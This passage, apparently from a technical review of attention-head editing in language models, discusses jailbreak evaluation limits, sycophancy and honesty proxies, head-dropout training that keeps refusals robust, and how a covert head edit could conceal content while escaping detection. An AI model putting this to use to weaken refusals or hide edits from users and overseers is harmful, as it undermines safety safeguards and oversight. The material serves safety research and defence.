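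1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ = 87% before the edit, and 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ = 63% after it.

An average can also hide prompts on which the edit does nothing. Let p(x) be the probability of a harmful answer to prompt x, and q(x) the share of that prompt in the test. The test measures

average rate = Σ q(x) p(x)

whereas a guarantee would require p(x) to stay below some limit for every possible x. Suppose 99 of 100 test prompts produce harmful answers 1% of the time and the last one always does. The average is 1.99%. An edit that eliminates harmful answers to the first 99 prompts halves the average to 1%, but the last prompt still works every time, and it is the one an attacker would look for.

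Head edits are likely to leave such prompts available because an edit's effect depends on what the heads write on each prompt. If other parts of the model supply a harmful word, the edit has no direct effect on that word's score. If the edit does lower the score, a prompt that raises it by the same amount in some other way cancels the edit, and the method doesn't limit how far a prompt can raise the score.

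Testing more prompts gives a more precise estimate of an edit's average effect, but it does not guarantee the effect on any one prompt. The estimate applies only to prompts drawn in the same way, and people who try to break a model choose theirs differently.

α may not even work as a smooth dial. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), researchers tried to make a model comply less often with jailbreak prompts. Multiplying the outputs of important heads by 0.5, 1.5 or 2 had weak and inconsistent effects. Setting the outputs to zero reduced compliance much more and left behaviour on benign requests close to normal. That is a good result for head editing, although the researchers still call it a coarse edit. It also means that the effect of a moderate α says little about what a stronger one will do.

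### Words are easier than dispositions

A program can check whether a caption contains a colour word, but no list of words identifies honesty. The sentence "the bridge is safe" contains the same words whether it is a lie, a mistake or the truth, and a single answer may show no sign of intent. To edit heads for a disposition such as honesty, researchers need a measurable proxy for it.

Words that tend to accompany a behaviour can sometimes be used to identify it. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time*, wanted to control how often a model checks its work or changes its approach. They split its written reasoning into steps, labelled a step "non-linear" if it contained a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", and trained a probe on each head to recognise these steps.

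In a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, researchers edited the 7% of heads with the most accurate probes by subtracting a multiple of each head's average output on non-linear steps. The model normally solved one problem in 17 steps, but took 12 when they suppressed non-linear steps and 45 when they enhanced them. It reached the correct answer each time. Over 100 problems, the number of steps varied with the strength of the edit, while the same edit to the 7% of heads with the least accurate probes barely changed it.

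This works because the behaviour uses recognisable words and visibly changes the length of the output. The label is still only a proxy for the behaviour, since a model can check a result without writing "Wait" or write the word without checking anything.

When no words mark the disposition, researchers usually turn to probes or average differences computed from labelled examples. Steering heads chosen this way can make a model much less accurate. A second paper called *COMPASS* (2026), unrelated to the attention edit of that name described earlier, used Inference-Time Intervention to steer the heads whose outputs best revealed whether an answer was correct. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, fell from 40.8% to 23.6% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 53.8% to 30.6% for Qwen3-4B. The paper recommends ranking heads by how much their contribution moves the scores of the next token in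 the desired direction. This selects heads that affect the output, but someone still has to define the desired direction.

A single label may also cover several behaviours. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) separates three modes of sycophancy and removes 96 heads in six layers, one at a time. Removing any one of 26 heads disrupted the same mode at least 1.5 times as much as the others. No head was selective for either of the other two modes, and two heads that the researchers had expected to be selective for them had almost no effect. An edit chosen on examples of one mode may therefore miss the others or affect all three.

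Removing the six most important heads together had only 0.17 to 0.24 of the effect that their separate removals would suggest. The paper attributes this to the heads compensating for each other, but they cannot do that when all six are missing. If they did back each other up, removing any one would have a small effect and removing all six would have a large one. The result fits better if the heads depend on one another, so that removing one disables much of what the rest do, or if other parts of the model compensate. Either way, the effects of removing heads separately are a poor guide to what a combined edit will do.

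The most convincing proxy for honesty is a test in which the researcher knows the truth and the model can report it. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) uses such a test for one narrow case. The researchers inject a change corresponding to one of ten candidate words into the model's activations, ask the model to choose a word, and study which heads shift their attention as a result. Because the researchers made the change themselves, they can check the model's answer against a fact about its own state. The test measures whether the model reports this kind of change accurately, but not whether it would be honest when it could gain from lying.

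The final evaluation also needs a different measure from the stand-in used to choose the heads. If the same probe is used for both, the edit may change what the probe detects without changing the model's behaviour.

### Spreading safety behaviour over more heads

A behaviour that depends on only a few attention heads is easy to edit, but also easy to disrupt. For example, disabling a few heads can weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, propose preventing this with Attention Head-level Dropout (AHD), which switches off random heads during safety training so that the model has to learn to refuse without relying on any particular ones.

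The method has three parts.

1. Collect the model's own answers to 256 harmful instructions and to a set of harmless ones.
2. When training on the harmful instructions, switch off each head with a probability of 0.5 and double the outputs of the heads that remain, so that the expected total stays the same. This applies to every layer.
3. When training on the harmless instructions, leave all heads on, so that the model keeps its normal answers.

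The two parts of the training objective are added together:

loss = 0.2 × (loss on harmful instructions, random heads off) + 0.8 × (loss on harmless instructions, all heads on)

For example, if refusals depended on eight particular heads, the random switching would leave all eight active in only 1 of 256 training passes on average. The model could reduce its loss on the other passes only by building the same behaviour into other heads.

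Huang and colleagues tested four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. After the training, disabling a small group of heads no longer undermined the models' refusals. They also ran four automated jailbreak attacks and had another model judge whether the answers were harmful. Each table cell gives the original model's figure, then the figure after AHD. The attack column gives the lowest and highest rates among the four attacks. "Harmless requests refused" is measured on a benchmark of requests that sound dangerous but aren't.

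| Model | Harmful answers under attack | MMLU | GSM8K | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 38–100% → 0–0.7% | 46.4 → 45.6 | 23.0 → 21.4 | 79.1% → 81.1% |
| Llama-3 | 74–100% → 0–1.3% | 65.0 → 63.8 | 75.7 → 75.7 | 62.6% → 60.2% |
| Qwen | 81–100% → 0–2% | 54.2 → 53.2 | 50.3 → 49.9 | 54.3% → 54.2% |
| Qwen-2 | 75–100% → 0.7–21% | 69.9 → 70.0 | 73.2 → 73.0 | 14.5% → 13.3% |

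The reduction is very large, and it did not come from refusing more harmless requests. The models lost little general ability. The biggest loss on the seven benchmarks was about 2.5 points, for Llama-2 on ARC's science questions. Huang and colleagues can't say whether such losses come from the dropout or from the narrow set of harmless instructions. Even lower dropout rates, of 0.1 and 0.3, could lead to overfitting and a notable loss of usefulness.

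It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from switching heads off, because the table compares the new models with the originals, and the new models also received extra safety training. A fairer comparison would be with models given the same training with all heads on. The researchers describe the defence as "strong, though not absolute", and one attack still succeeded 21% of the time against Qwen-2. These success rates are averages for four known attacks, so it is uncertain how well the defence would work on untested prompts.

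Spreading a safety behaviour across many heads means a small edit can't easily remove it, but probably can't strengthen or correct it either. That tradeoff seems worthwhile for refusals. When users may want to adjust a style or topic, having it depend on only a few heads is more useful than dangerous.

### Who can edit a model and who can tell

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can edit its heads, including developers, companies that host models, and people who download open ones. People who use a model through a website or a programming interface normally can't, because the provider runs the computation and returns only text. *Erase or Hide?* points out that some providers sell fine-tuning, so their customers may still be able to retrain a hosted model. If the provider had used an edit to suppress knowledge, training on a customer's ordinary data might bring some of it back.

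Basile and colleagues warn that their technique could also "conceal or amplify certain content". A company could, for example, make its assistant mention a competitor less often. Unlike an instruction in a prompt, a stored edit gives the model no text that it could accidentally repeat to a user.

Such an edit is hard to notice without the original model. It doesn't change the file size or running time. Inverting a head only flips the signs of some weights, so any statistic based on their magnitudes stays the same. No sign pattern is normal or abnormal on its own either, because a head's output depends on the product of its value and output matrices, and flipping the signs of both leaves that product unchanged.

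Anyone with the original weights can easily detect an edit by comparing the two files, which shows which heads differ and by what factor. If the developer publishes a checksum, a short code computed from the whole file, anyone can confirm that a downloaded copy is unmodified. Users of a hosted model can do neither. They can only compare its answers with those of another copy, which is inefficient unless they have some idea of what might be missing.

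### How large the tested models are

The models in *Head Pursuit* have at most 13 billion parameters. Genadi and colleagues steered sycophancy heads in models of 3 and 4 billion parameters and left larger models to future work. *Gaze Heads* includes a 32-billion-parameter model, which needed five times as many heads as the 8-billion version. LocUS used the largest model among the studies discussed here, DeepSeek-67B, and added vectors to heads instead of rescaling them.

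Zhang and colleagues also tested mixture-of-experts models. These replace each MLP block with many smaller ones, the experts, and use only a few of them for each token. They still have ordinary attention heads, so the same edits apply. For these tests, Zhang and colleagues removed from each selected head's output x the part that points along its vector v for non-linear reasoning, then restored the original length:

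x′ = ‖x‖ · (x − (x · v)v) / ‖x − (x · v)v‖

where v has length one. This leaves no strength to tune. The table shows the results on AIME, a mathematics competition. The last two models are mixtures of experts.

| Model | Accuracy, AIME 2025 | Fewer tokens, AIME 2025 | Fewer tokens, AIME 2022–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-1.5B | 17.0% → 20.3% | 22.5% | 21.4% |
| R1-7B | 43.5% → 43.5% | 33.4% | 30.8% |
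| R1-32B | 57.7% → 61.0% | 19.4% | 15.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.0% → 56.7% | 22.4% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | 73.30% → 73.33% | 8.6% | 8.6% |

The edit shortened the reasoning in every model without lowering accuracy, though the reductions were mostly smaller in the three larger models. The accuracy gains are less certain. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so GPT-OSS-20B's gain of 6.7 points corresponds to two problems.

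This edit is also much broader than changing 1% of the heads. Zhang and colleagues steered about 38% of all heads, a share they chose by testing the two smallest models on AIME 2022–24. They say fixing the share avoids tuning on test questions, but the AIME 2022–24 results for those two models come from the same problems used to choose it. The larger models are a cleaner test because the share was already fixed.

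No study found so far reports a head edit in a model above 67 billion parameters or in a deployed commercial model. Companies may have tried such edits without publishing the results. Outside researchers cannot edit closed models because they lack access to the weights. Larger open models are available, but they take more computing power to run and have more heads to search. It is therefore unknown whether editing 1% of heads would be enough in a much larger model, or whether the behaviour would be spread too widely for a small edit to control.
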